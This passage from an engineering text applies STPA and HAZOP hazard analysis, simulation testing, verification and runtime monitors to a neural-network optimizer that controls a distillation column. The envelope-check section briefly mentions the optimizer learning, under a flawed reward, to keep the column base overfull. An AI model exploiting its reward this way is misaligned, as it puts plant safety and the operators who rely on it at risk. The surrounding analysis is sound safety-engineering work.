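| Missing feedback | No reading shows how far the cooling valve is open | Read the list of inputs |
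| Another controller | The developers release a version trained with the wrong pressure penalty | Recalculate the reward for known states |
| Process model or control algorithm | The network does not respond correctly to these readings | Run the model; the weights give no explanation |

The row on missing feedback identifies a problem that the earlier studies did not find. If the cooling water gets warmer, the pressure loop opens the condenser's cooling valve further and the pressure stays at 4 bar. The pressure starts to climb only when the valve is fully open. The optimizer does not read valve positions, so it may get no clear warning until the loop has used up its spare cooling. The team could add the valve position as an input, which means retraining the model, or avoid retraining by giving the operators an alarm at 90% open.

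Other scenarios start from a correct command. The optimizer lowers the steam target, but an operator has put the steam loop in manual, or the valve sticks. A hotter feed could also produce extra vapour, so cutting the steam has less effect than usual. These causes are the same for a learned optimizer as for any other.

### The process model and control algorithm of a network

In STPA, the control algorithm is the rule a controller uses to choose its commands, and the process model is the controller's internal representation of the plant. Leveson and Thomas call the contents of this model beliefs. The word fits an operator better than a computer, but hand-written software can also store a false value and act on it.

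Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, illustrate the difference between a process model and a control algorithm with a drone that abandons a landing when it is nearly out of fuel. Its process model includes a strong crosswind at the landing site, which the software has inferred from sideways drift at altitude. Its control algorithm abandons the landing whenever the crosswind is too strong. Engineers can fix the process model by measuring the wind on the ground, or separately fix the control algorithm by giving low fuel priority over crosswind.

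A model predictive controller (MPC) also separates its process model, which is the table of gains, from its control algorithm, which is the search for the best moves.

The column's optimizer is a network that turns 40 readings into three targets in a single calculation. Rismani and colleagues suggest that a reinforcement learning agent's process model is its map of the environment, and that its control algorithm is its reward model. That could suit an agent that uses both while it runs. The column's optimizer uses neither while it runs, because the developers used the simulator and the reward only to set the weights.

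Suppose the pressure is 4.8 bar and the optimizer keeps the steam target at 8 t/h. The network may have learned to discount the pressure reading in these conditions, which would resemble a flaw in the process model. Or it may respond to the pressure but give more weight to the extra product, which would resemble a flaw in the control algorithm. The target would be the same in either case, so this test cannot distinguish between them. More tests could show which readings affect the target, but the network may contain no part that corresponds to either the process model or the control algorithm in the STPA diagram.

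The team can still ask what information the optimizer has. Its model receives only the current readings and keeps no memory of earlier ones. The operators expect it to stop when the level reading has been frozen for ten minutes, but it cannot distinguish a reading that has just reached 55% from one that has stayed there for hours. Training on the present inputs would not produce that behaviour, so another program on the server has to detect the frozen reading. The expected response to a steam trip has the same problem, because the model has no record of whether an operator has restarted the column.

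For each expected behaviour, the team asks what information the controller would need and whether any input supplies it. This check requires only the list of inputs and the form of the network, so asking about the controller's process model is useful even when nobody can find one in the weights. If an input does supply the information, a test can show whether the targets respond to that input.

The optimizer's commands are easier to list than their causes because engineers chose the commands. There are three, with known limits, and the team can use the mass balance to work out when each is dangerous. The optimizer's weights came from training, and nobody recorded a reason for any of them. "The model was poorly trained" would fit almost every unsafe command, so it doesn't help the team decide what to fix. Leveson and Thomas require a scenario involving bad feedback to explain why the feedback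 was bad, and by that standard a scenario that only blames poor training is unfinished. The team should record the cause as unknown and list the conditions to test. RL-STPA, a variant of the method, uses simulation to look for such conditions.

### STPA before a neural network's flight tests

Bowers and Thomas faced the same problem with a real aircraft. In July 2023, a US Air Force test squadron first flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under neural network control. The developers had trained the networks by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The networks commanded the aircraft's roll rate, throttle and normal acceleration, which is roughly how hard it pulls up or pushes down.

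Before the flights, the team used STPA to study the test operation. They treated the networks as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the protections around them were adequate. Command limiters kept each command between a minimum and a maximum, much like the column's clamps, and an automatic system disabled the network if the aircraft passed a speed or altitude limit. The remote pilot could also disable the network at any time.

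The study found that the command limiters did not prevent unsafe combinations of commands and did not account for earlier commands. The network could therefore have rocked the aircraft in ever larger swings without exceeding any single limit. The column's clamps have the same weaknesses, except that they also limit the size of each move.

The team also found that nobody could easily change the limits at which the automatic system acted, so testing it would have meant flying up to the real limits. A plant has the same problem if the only way to test a pressure trip is to raise the pressure to 6 bar.

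The remaining finding was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing. The display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but the network was not always in control when it was. On the column, a display showing "automatic" would be just as misleading if the program that copies the readings had stalled.

The work took three sessions of four, five and two days, and the first two included training in STPA. Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis. They judged the protections effective but imperfect. Because the design was already fixed, the team had to deal with some problems through test procedures, and Bowers and Thomas advise using STPA during design instead. Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook, so this is not an independent assessment of the method. The team also had no parallel HAZOP to compare its findings with.

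### The analysis of insulin dosing

The insulin study by Rismani and colleagues is closer to process control, since the controller measures a concentration and adjusts a flow. Researchers in Canada were developing a reinforcement learning agent to set doses for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's glucose and pumps insulin automatically. The project was at the research stage. One analyst worked with two reinforcement learning specialists for seven or eight months, though the paper gives the frequency of their meetings as monthly in one place and every two weeks in another.

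The first part of the analysis covered the device in use and only two hazards, a dose that was too large or too small. The agent set the amount and timing of each insulin dose, the pump delivered the dose, and a sensor monitored glucose. From these four commands, the analysts identified 17 unsafe control actions, such as a delayed dose. They also noted that the patient had no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the agent.

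They then listed seven loss scenarios. Five concern the equipment: an inaccurate sensor, a broken sensor, a sensor that samples at the wrong frequency, a damaged pump or tube, and a pump controller that is out of tune with the agent's commands. The other two are "improper design and training" of the algorithm and "improper design of the reward function". An engineer could act on each of the equipment scenarios, but the other two are broad categories that need further investigation.

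The second part of the analysis supplied some of that detail by treating the developer as the controller. The developer's commands included choosing the reward, the simulated patients, the agent's inputs and the time of evaluation. The resulting scenarios were more specific. The reward might favour a quick drop in glucose over the patient's long-term health, the simulated patients might not represent some groups of real ones, or the inputs might omit an important measurement. This is a good argument for including the developers in the column's control structure, although the analysts could still only say what might have gone wrong in training.

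Rismani and colleagues found that the step for unsafe control actions needed little change for AI systems. They also describe a class of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which safeguards don't keep up with retraining, updates or wider use. Ordinary plant modifications already create this problem. Because the column optimizer's weights are fixed, the problem can arise only when a new version is released or the plant changes how it uses the optimizer. The study could not measure what it missed. Because the results depend on who does the analysis, Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts work on the same system and comparing their lists.

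### A survey of 31 papers and DeepSTPA

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) looked for gaps across a larger set of studies in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Qi had also led the work on HILLS, the three-level version of HAZOP. Their search found 144 papers, of which 59 did more than mention STPA in passing, and 31 remained after the final selection. Road vehicles were the most common subject in the survey's table, with 11 papers. The rest included ships, drones and robots, but no entry names a process plant. The search terms also included robotics and autonomous systems in general, so some of the papers may cover machines whose controllers learned very little.

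Of the 31 studies, 17 changed STPA or combined it with another method, and 14 used it unchanged. Four derived test cases from the analysis. Qi and colleagues found two gaps: all but two of the studies modelled only the system in operation, leaving out how developers collected data and trained the model, and none modelled the inside of a component, so a whole neural network appeared as one box.

DeepSTPA extends the control structure to include the stages of development and the layers of the network. It was tried on a car's emergency brake controlled by reinforcement learning. The new unsafe control actions included "incomplete reward function design", "wrong hyperparameter setting" and a layer that extracts too little information because its window is too large.

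Extending the analysis to development is useful but doesn't need a new method. Leveson and Thomas already treat development processes as one way of controlling safety, and Rismani and colleagues analysed the insulin developer's decisions with the usual four steps.

Extending the analysis into the network's layers is less convincing. The size of a layer's window is a design choice, and it counts as a command only if "command" means anything that affects the output. "Wrong hyperparameter setting" also lacks a context, so a reader cannot tell when the setting would be unsafe. For one fault inside the network, the paper lists causes such as poor generalisation and too few informative rewards, and remedies such as replaying past experience during training. These are standard in reinforcement learning, and a developer could have listed them without knowing that the system was a brake.

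Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. Their evidence is a table that rates the hazards found by STPA as "partially" comprehensive and those found by DeepSTPA as "comprehensively" identified. They assigned the ratings themselves and give no count of hazards or hours. Their baseline was another group's published analysis of an emergency brake, so the two methods did not start from the same system description. They acknowledge that DeepSTPA takes longer and is more complex.

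### Comparisons between STPA and HAZOP

Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA itself. They write that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found all the causal scenarios the older method found and many more. They add that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA found its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

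Hiding the accident from the analysts is a good precaution, because people who know what happened tend to identify the hazards that led to it. But the handbook deliberately omits references, and for evidence it points only to a website of workshop presentations that cover some of the comparisons. It does not report how many people were on each team, how long they worked or what counted as a scenario. Using past accidents also favours the newer method. If a plant had an accident after a HAZOP, the HAZOP probably missed something, as in Leveson's example of the fertilizer plant. A fair sample would include hazards that a HAZOP found and the plant then fixed, but those hazards caused no accident to investigate.

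Other comparisons rely on judgement. Qi and colleagues took their rating table from a 2021 study by Sun, Li and Zio, who compared HAZOP, STPA and two other methods on an automatic emergency brake. Its rows include comprehensiveness, cost and difficulty. VTT, a Finnish research centre, reviewed HAZOP and STPA alongside two older methods for nuclear control systems. In *Stpa*, Rodriguez and Díaz Moreno argue for using STPA in process plants on the grounds that accidents still happen every day despite all the layers of protection. That is a reason to try something new, but it does not show that STPA would have prevented those accidents.

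The theoretical part of the claim is that STPA covers everything HAZOP does, because a chain of failures is one kind of control problem. Even if STPA could include every HAZOP finding, it may not prompt a team to think of them. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two vessels are or how a fire would spread. For example, a HAZOP team considering "reverse flow" in a pipe would think about a missing non-return valve, whereas an STPA team would have to reach it through a command or the behaviour of the column.

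HAZOP is also less focused on broken parts than its critics sometimes suggest. Leveson and Thomas note that it starts from deviations rather than failures. For example, "no flow" covers a valve that closed on command as well as one that broke.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which is hard to reconcile with the handbook. Both could be right if they are based on different comparisons, since a HAZOP of a whole plant can take weeks while an STPA of one controller can take a few days.

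Counting scenarios makes the comparison harder still. A stuck level transmitter might take one row in a HAZOP but appear in STPA as a cause under eight unsafe control actions, which makes eight scenarios. A comparison should therefore count distinct problems that lead to different actions.

By that measure, STPA added several items to the column's list: the optimizer has no signal from the trip, no cooling-valve position and no memory that would let it detect a frozen reading. The earlier studies found the burst of stored messages and the two-minute alarm response. But this comparison is a poor test of either method, because anyone doing the STPA would already know the column well from the earlier studies.

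A plant could run a better one by giving the same description to two teams that have never seen the column, with equal time and similar experience. Suppose the HAZOP team finds 40 distinct problems, the STPA team finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. Together they have found 60. If the teams worked independently and every problem was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

40 × 50 / 30 ≈ 67

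so about seven problems would be missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy problems, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

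## Using simulation to find scenarios that analysts did not list

Some problems missing from both teams' lists will involve conditions that nobody thought to ask about. A simulator can help engineers find these problems, because they can run the optimizer through thousands of upsets without putting the column at risk. They still have to decide which upsets to try and what counts as a failure.

### From a deviation list to a test plan

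The deviation list supplies most of the test plan. Rows about the feed, the equipment or the readings become disturbances that an engineer adds to the simulator, each with a range of sizes. Rows about the optimizer's targets become things to measure, such as the level at which the draw starts to rise. For the column, a first plan might use four disturbances:

| Deviation | Disturbance in the simulator | Values to try |
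|---|---|---|
| New supplier's feed | Extra light material | 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% |
| Loss of cooling | Share of the condenser's cooling lost | 0, 10, 20 and 30% |
| Late analyser result | Delay | 0, 10 and 20 minutes |
| Level reads low | Error in the reading | 0, 3 and 6% |

A grid search, which tries every combination, covers 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 settings. Running each setting 20 times to allow for random noise in the readings makes 3,600 runs. If the simulator takes ten seconds to simulate an eight-hour shift, the full search takes ten hours. Three more disturbances with four values each would multiply the time by 64, to almost 27 days.

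A grid can also miss faults that lie between its values, so it makes sense to add runs with values drawn at random from the whole range.

The simulated ranges should extend beyond those used in training. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) describes such tests for a learned controller at LIGO, an observatory that measures tiny movements of mirrors. Before using the controller on the real instrument, its developers increased the simulated ground vibration by a factor of up to ten, changed the simulated system's dynamics and added sudden jolts, because their method had no mathematical guarantee of robustness.

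When a simulation run fails, the developer brings it back to the team as a new worksheet row. Suppose the base overfills whenever the feed has 75% more light material and the level transmitter reads 6% low. A process engineer would remember that light feed can also make the transmitter read low, so one delivery can cause both, whereas a developer might see two independent faults and dismiss the combination as unlikely. The team can then use purchasing records to estimate how often such deliveries arrive, and use that frequency for the demand rate.

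### RL-STPA and the delivery drone

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of testing into STPA. It defines losses and hazards in the usual way but replaces the control structure with a list of subtasks, because a network that turns readings directly into actions has no separate parts to draw. The subtasks can come from the phases of a mission, groups of situations in which the network's units respond similarly, or domain experts. Developers train one network on the whole mission and then test it on each subtask.

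For each subtask, the analysts list unsafe control actions and vary the disturbances over a grid to find when they occur. The suggested disturbances include sensor noise, readings up to five frames late, slow actuators, and wind of up to 40 mph. The recorded runs show which failures occur with which conditions, but not why the network produced a particular action. The analysts use the results to set limits on where the network may operate and to change its reward or training conditions. The developers then retrain it and repeat the tests until the remaining scenarios are acceptable.

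A list of subtasks leaves out the operators, the DCS and the trips. The column's team can include them by keeping its control structure, with the optimizer as one box, and adding subtasks such as a change of feed, a loss of cooling and the recovery.

The paper's example is a simulated quadcopter that delivers parcels in a forest. Its subtasks are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, in which the drone had to fly past a tree to a target on the other side. Over 20 runs, it always succeeded in still air and in a 2.25 m/s breeze. Success fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. In still air, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three reduced success to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance actions that were too large or too small.

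The success rate counts some unsafe runs as successes. The drone was supposed to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and breaking this distance is the first hazard on the study's list. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone came closer than this in runs counted as successes. A column team would make the same mistake if it counted every shift without an overflow at the column base as a success, even when the level rose above its 80% limit.

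The developers then planned extra training at each wind speed and a penalty for flying too close. The paper omits the results for lack of space, but the group's slides from the previous September, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), report that adding wind to the training raised success from 55% to 95%. They also state that the drone kept its minimum distance in the baseline runs, which the later paper contradicts. If the training used the same wind speeds as the tests, testing at other speeds or in gusts would be a fairer check.

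### What 20 runs can show

If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 20 runs:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

The perfect score in still air is therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. One failure in 20 runs gives an upper bound of about 22%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developers would need 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs with only one.

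Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, provided the obstacles do not vary in size. At that wind speed it failed once in 20 runs, so the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. Even the observed 5% is high, since each run involved a single tree. If a delivery meant passing 20 such trees, with an independent 5% chance of failure at each, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of deliveries would succeed.

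The tests support the claim that strong wind is a problem. The drone failed 9 of 20 runs in 9 m/s wind, so its true failure rate at that wind speed is very likely above 25%. Nobody tested it between 4.5 and 9 m/s, so it is unclear where performance starts to fall sharply.

The choice of formula also affects how many runs are necessary. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) uses a general bound that works for any number of failures:

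true success rate ≥ observed success rate − √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ at 5%, 20 perfect runs guarantee a success rate of only 70%, and guaranteeing a 99% success rate takes 18,445. The first formula requires far fewer runs when there are no failures.

Either result applies to only one set of weights. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) tested learned controllers on a simulated reactor based on a real incident. Above 480 K (207°C), a second reaction can run away, much as it did at T2. One controller, trained from a poor set of random starting weights, exceeded this limit in three of ten test runs. Because the random starting weights can affect safety, a retrained optimizer needs its own tests.

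Developers often train many versions of a controller and keep the best, which can make a weak controller look good. "Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control" tried several network sizes and training settings and picked the controller with the lowest percentage of constraint violations for comparison. If 30 versions each fail in 10% of runs, each has a 12% chance of passing 20 test runs, so three or four will probably pass them all by luck. Developers should test the chosen version again on new runs.

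Simulation makes much larger samples practical. Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, trained a network to imitate an MPC on a stirred-tank reactor. They then simulated 150,000 runs, slightly more than the 145,087 their method required, and none broke a limit on temperature or concentration. They claim with 99.9999% confidence that at most one run in 10,000 would break a limit. Each run covers 40 hours, so a reactor that repeated such runs continuously would break a limit, on average, at most once in about 46 years.

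That failure rate would be far lower than the 0.1 failures a year that teams usually assume for ordinary control. But the runs varied only the starting conditions and a small amount of measurement noise. None included a stuck sensor, a fouled heat exchanger or a change of feed, so the bound does not apply to those upsets.

### Searching for failures

Grids and random runs can spend most of their time on conditions that the controller handles well. Failure search, or falsification, uses the result of each run to choose the next one. As Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) explain in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the software first turns the requirement into a score that is positive when a run passes and negative when it fails. For the column's base, this could be

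score = 90 − highest level in the run

A run that peaks at 74% scores 16, and one that peaks at 89% scores 1. The search adjusts the feed, cooling and sensor errors to lower the score until the score becomes negative or the search has used all its allowed runs. A pass/fail result would be the same for both runs, so it could not guide the search toward the 89% run, which is much closer to a failure.

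A score that combines several limits can misdirect the search when their margins are on different scales. The score is usually the smallest margin, so if the level is 5 points below its 90% limit and the pressure is 0.5 bar below its 5 bar limit, the search concentrates on the pressure. Yet only an eighth of the level's normal margin remains, compared with half of the pressure's. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) call this the scale problem in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. A simple remedy is to divide each margin by its normal size.

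A report on an annual competition between search programs includes a test case close to process control. A neural network controls a steam condenser, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a 35-second run. The programs could vary the incoming steam flow only between 3.99 and 4.01. One of them, FReaK, found a violation in all ten of its trials, after 45 simulations on average. It fits a simple model to the runs so far, calculates which input should come closest to a violation, tries that input in the full simulator and refits the model.

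No other program with results for this version of the case found a violation, although each had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. One of them, ATheNA, lets engineers add their own score to guide the search. The score used here favored large swings in steam flow near the end of the run, which was sensible but did not lead to a violation. A plant that had used only one of these other programs could have reported thousands of simulations without a failure, even though a 0.25% change in steam flow could cause one.

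Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to choose the inputs. It matched or beat every program in the competition on 14 of 21 requirements. For a car that must stay below a speed limit, it found a violation on the first simulation in every trial. It found none on the condenser in ten trials of up to 100 simulations each. The name "throttle" suggests how to break a speed limit, but a tiny range of steam flows probably doesn't suggest how to cause a violation on the condenser. The paper also lists random sampling as failing on the condenser, but Khandait and colleagues say that nobody assessed it on that version.

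*STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) also searches for scenarios, using a learning agent. It differs from the similarly named RL-STPA, which examines a controller that is already trained. In STPA-RL, analysts carry out the first three steps of STPA by hand, and the agent then explores a model of the system to produce loss scenarios. The example models the sliding doors on a railway platform, with 24 states and two commands, "open" and "close", for a total of 48 combinations. The agent earns rewards for safe commands, and the software records the path whenever the agent gives an unsafe one. This produced 38 loss scenarios, such as the doors opening while the train is moving.

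Rewarding safe behaviour is an odd way to look for accidents, since a better-trained agent should find fewer of them. The frequencies are also hard to use, because they depend on the agent's mistakes and on how often the model put an obstacle in the doorway. Failing to close the doors before departure, for example, made up 38% of the hazards. An analyst could check all 48 combinations by hand in four hours, at five minutes each. That would be impossible for the column, with its 40 continuous readings, so a search would be more useful there, but Chang and colleagues had not yet tried their method on a larger system.

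FReaK searches for the worst input rather than drawing inputs at random from normal operation, so its results do not give a failure rate. Finding a failure after 45 simulations does not mean that one run in 45 would fail in service, and engineers cannot apply the formula for 20 runs to an unsuccessful search.

### Proving a limit over a range of conditions

Formal verification is meant to cover every path from a range of starting points. Verification software calculates the lowest and highest commands the network could give for any readings in the range. It then uses a plant model to calculate the range of states the plant could reach by the next step under those commands, and repeats the process from that new range. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) is a paper on such calculations.

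Suppose the column's base is between 60 and 62% full, and the feed, reflux and boil-off together add between 9 and 11 t/h. If the network's draw target is between 9.5 and 10.5 t/h for all such readings, the net flow lies between

9 − 10.5 = −1.5 t/h and 11 − 9.5 = +1.5 t/h

After one minute, the level must be between about 59.6 and 62.4%. If the bounds on the flows stay the same, the top of the range passes 80% after 44 minutes. The actual level might never reach 80%, because the optimizer might always raise the draw when more liquid arrives, while the calculation pairs the highest inflow with the lowest draw at every step. The software has therefore neither proved the limit nor found a failure. Engineers can split the starting range into smaller pieces or use a method that tracks which draws go with which levels, but both take more computing.

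Published examples have far fewer state variables than a column simulator. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests its method on a moving cart, a car with four state variables and an aircraft with six. A simulator that tracks the amount and composition of the liquid on each of a column's 30 trays has at least 60 state variables.

Another approach is to design an MPC that keeps the plant within its limits even if its commands are wrong by up to a stated amount, then train a network to imitate it and show that the network's commands never differ from the MPC's by more than that amount. The MPC's guarantees then also apply to the network, so engineers don't have to analyse the network's behaviour from scratch. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the difference stayed below the allowed value in simulations from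 100 random starting points, and no run broke a constraint. On their own, 100 runs without a violation would only put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, so the guarantee depends on bounding the difference over the whole operating region.

This suits a plant that already has a trusted MPC and needs a faster version. It wouldn't help with the column's optimizer, which learned from a reward and has no MPC to match.

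### When the simulator is wrong

Tests, searches and proofs all depend on a model of the plant. The column's simulator does not model the liquid on the trays, so none of these methods can find a flooded tray, however many times the engineers run it.

Small errors in the numbers can matter as much as missing physics. Take the late draw correction from the deviation list, which starts at 85% with the base filling at 2 t/h and stops the level at 89%. In the simulator, that run passes a 90% limit. Now suppose the real reboiler is slightly fouled and boils off 2% less liquid than the simulator predicts. With 40 t/h boiling off, this adds 0.8 t/h to the base, which now fills at 2.8 t/h. The draw takes 20 minutes to catch up, and during that time the level rises by

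½ × 2.8 × (20/60) / 6 ≈ 7.8 points

The level reaches about 93%, and behaviour that passed in simulation triggers the proposed trip. Repeating the simulation 150,000 times would give a very precise but wrong estimate. The study by Xie and colleagues has the same limit, because it used the same reactor equations in training and testing.

In physical experiments reported in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), controllers trained on an accurate model coped with disturbances and small mismatches. A controller trained on a poor model failed on the physical equipment after doing well in simulation, so its simulated results would not have revealed the problem.

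Engineers can vary the simulator's parameters as well as the disturbances. *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control* (2025) did this for a simulated bioprocess that makes fatty acids. With 25% uncertainty in the model, the process made about 15% less product on average than with none, though still much more than under a fixed strategy. A hazard study also needs the worst runs, because a modest drop in the average can hide a few dangerous ones. Varying the parameters also cannot account for physics that the model leaves out.

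Replaying real upsets is a better test of what the simulator is missing. The column's logs include about 20 hours of serious upsets, and the engineers can hold some of them back when they fit the simulator, then check whether it reproduces them. If the recorded pressure difference across the trays rises and the simulated one does not, the simulator may well be leaving out the buildup of liquid on the trays.

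Simulator errors can also produce failures that would never happen on the column. Before the plant pays for a new safeguard, a process engineer should check the failing run against a mass balance or the logs. This is usually manageable because a failed run, unlike a clean set of runs, gives the engineer a specific sequence of events to examine.

*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a simulated stirred-tank reactor as its example, suggests fine-tuning the controller's network with data from the real process, because differences between the process and the model can make what the network learned offline suboptimal. Like any other retraining, this would call for new tests.

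Experiments with learned process controllers on physical equipment may still be some way off. Kummer, whose group has trained agents to recognise the start of a reactor runaway, lists a laboratory pilot plant as future work.

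## Turning findings into limits, fallbacks and independent protection

The column's team now has worksheet rows, unsafe control actions and failed simulator runs, and each needs a response. Retraining the model might remove one fault, but somebody then has to repeat the study on the new version. Most of the responses are therefore made outside the model. They limit what it can command, restrict when it may run, specify what takes over when it stops, and add protection that works regardless of what the model does.

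### Official guidance

In technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO and IEC also prefer designs that tolerate a failure over designs that rely only on a better model. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. Level A is AI inside a safety system, and level B is AI that engineers use only to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a safety system has to act. At level D, the AI is kept separate from the safety function so that it cannot affect it. The column's optimizer belongs at level C.

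The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle class I and, with extra methods, class II, but no adequate set of methods was known for class III in 2024. Deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. At level D, however, the methods in existing standards apply to all three classes, so a plant has an incentive to claim that level as soon as it installs a separate trip. The claim would be weak here because the optimizer would still affect how often the trip has to act.

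Nemko, a certification company, points out that TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440. They registered the guidance part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period for a draft of the examples part closed in April 2026.

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries issued voluntary advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In the US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice, and they want people involved in its decisions. Nobody could approve the optimizer's targets 1,440 times a day, but the agencies also suggest thresholds at which a person has to step in. The DCS could, for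 example, hold any target that has moved more than 20% of its range in an hour until an operator confirms it, though this would also delay a necessary cut in steam.

### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | Stops | Lets through | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp on value and rate | A draw target of 50 t/h, or a sudden jump | A slow move to a harmful value | Software limits each message instead of each minute |
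| Limit on a combination | Two columns taking more steam than the boiler can spare | An imbalance within the meters' error | The feed meter reads low |
| Envelope check | Running on a feed unlike any in training | Wrong targets in familiar conditions | Frequent false alarms lead operators to disable it |
| Rule-based monitor | Late or reversed corrections | Any hazard without a rule | It reads the same faulty transmitter |
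| Fallback to the DCS | Further errors by the optimizer | An upset already under way | It holds targets that no longer suit the column |
| Separate high-level trip | Overfilling, whatever the cause | Hazards other than high level | It has a hidden fault, or someone has bypassed it |

### Clamps and limits on combinations

At 2% of its range per minute, the steam target takes 50 minutes to cross the whole range. This gives operators time to notice that the target is heading for its limit, but it does not stop the base (sump) from filling. In the process HAZOP's worst case, the level reached 90% in about 16 minutes, and the alarm came only two minutes before that.

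Halving all three rate limits would help only a little. The level would take about 23 minutes to reach 90%, and the operator would have three minutes after the alarm. The slower limits would also delay correct moves. If the plant lost a quarter of its cooling, cutting the steam from 8 to 6 t/h would take 33 minutes instead of 17, and the pressure would peak at about 5.3 bar instead of 4.9, exceeding the 5 bar limit. Letting steam fall faster than it rises would help the pressure recover sooner, but a mistaken cut would fill the base faster.

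According to TR 5469, very tight limits can also make a learned component behave like its limiter, which removes the reason for using one. Plant staff can check for this by counting how often the clamps are active.

A limit on the combination of targets deals with the filling base more directly. The DCS could calculate the net flow into the base from the measured feed and the three proposed targets, and reject any set that would add more than 1 t/h. Since the flow figures may be wrong by another 1 t/h in total, the true surplus could reach 2 t/h. At that rate the level would take 72 minutes to rise from 50% to 90%, instead of 16. The limit still does not stop the filling, because it does not depend on the current level.

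### Checking the training envelope

An envelope check stops the optimizer if the current readings are too different from those used in training. Separate limits on each reading miss unfamiliar combinations, and TR 5469 adds that how the readings change over time matters. For example, the training data may include a feed of 30 t/h but no rise from 24 to 30 t/h in five minutes.

The threshold is hard to set. If one ordinary minute in 1,000 fails the check, the optimizer will stop unnecessarily about 1.4 times a day, and operators may soon disable the check. Requiring three failures in a row would remove many false alarms but delay necessary stops by two minutes.

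The check also cannot detect bad behaviour that the optimizer learned in training. Under the original reward, the optimizer scored higher by keeping the base overfull, so its training would have included many hours in that state, and the check would not flag it as unfamiliar.

### A monitor that overrides the model

A rule-based monitor reads the plant's measurements and changes the model's command when a written rule requires it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of monitor. A filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the system within its limits. A switching monitor substitutes a prepared safe action and then returns control to the model. A latched monitor keeps control until the system meets stated conditions.

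Their filter uses a barrier constraint, which restricts movement towards a limit more tightly as the system gets closer to it. For the column's 80% level limit, the constraint could be

rate of rise ≤ 0.02 × (80 − level)

with the rate in percentage points a minute. The level may rise by 0.6 points a minute at 50%, by 0.2 at 70%, and not at all at 80%. In the case of the three small changes, the base fills at 0.56 points a minute. The filter leaves the targets alone until the level reaches 52%, then raises the draw by at most 0.04 t/h a minute. If the readings are right, the level approaches 80% without passing it.

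That correction is well within the draw's rate limit of 0.14 t/h per minute. But if reflux and steam both move towards their worst clamps, they add 0.9 t/h to the imbalance every minute, which is faster than the draw can correct. The filter must therefore also be able to hold the reflux and steam targets.

### STPA of the monitor itself

A monitor is another controller, so it can give unsafe commands too. Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a neural network and its protection together, for a hypothetical flight test in which the network flies an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A filter keeps the two apart and inside the permitted airspace. A second monitor gives control to a safety pilot on board if the aircraft exceeds limits such as speed. These are some of the ways they found that the filter could fail, with equivalents for the column:

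| Failure of the filter | Their requirement | Equivalent on the column |
|---|---|---|
| The position data are wrong | Check inputs against recent history; alert the pilot | The level transmitter sticks |
| The calculation finishes late | Finish within part of the available time | The monitor misses its one-minute slot |
| No safe command exists | Alert the pilot | The monitor starts too late to stop the rise |
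| Someone turns the filter back on after a limit has been passed | Check for this and give a warning first | An operator restarts the monitor with the level at 85% |
| The network sends no command | Use its last command in the calculation | The monitor keeps working from an old draw target |

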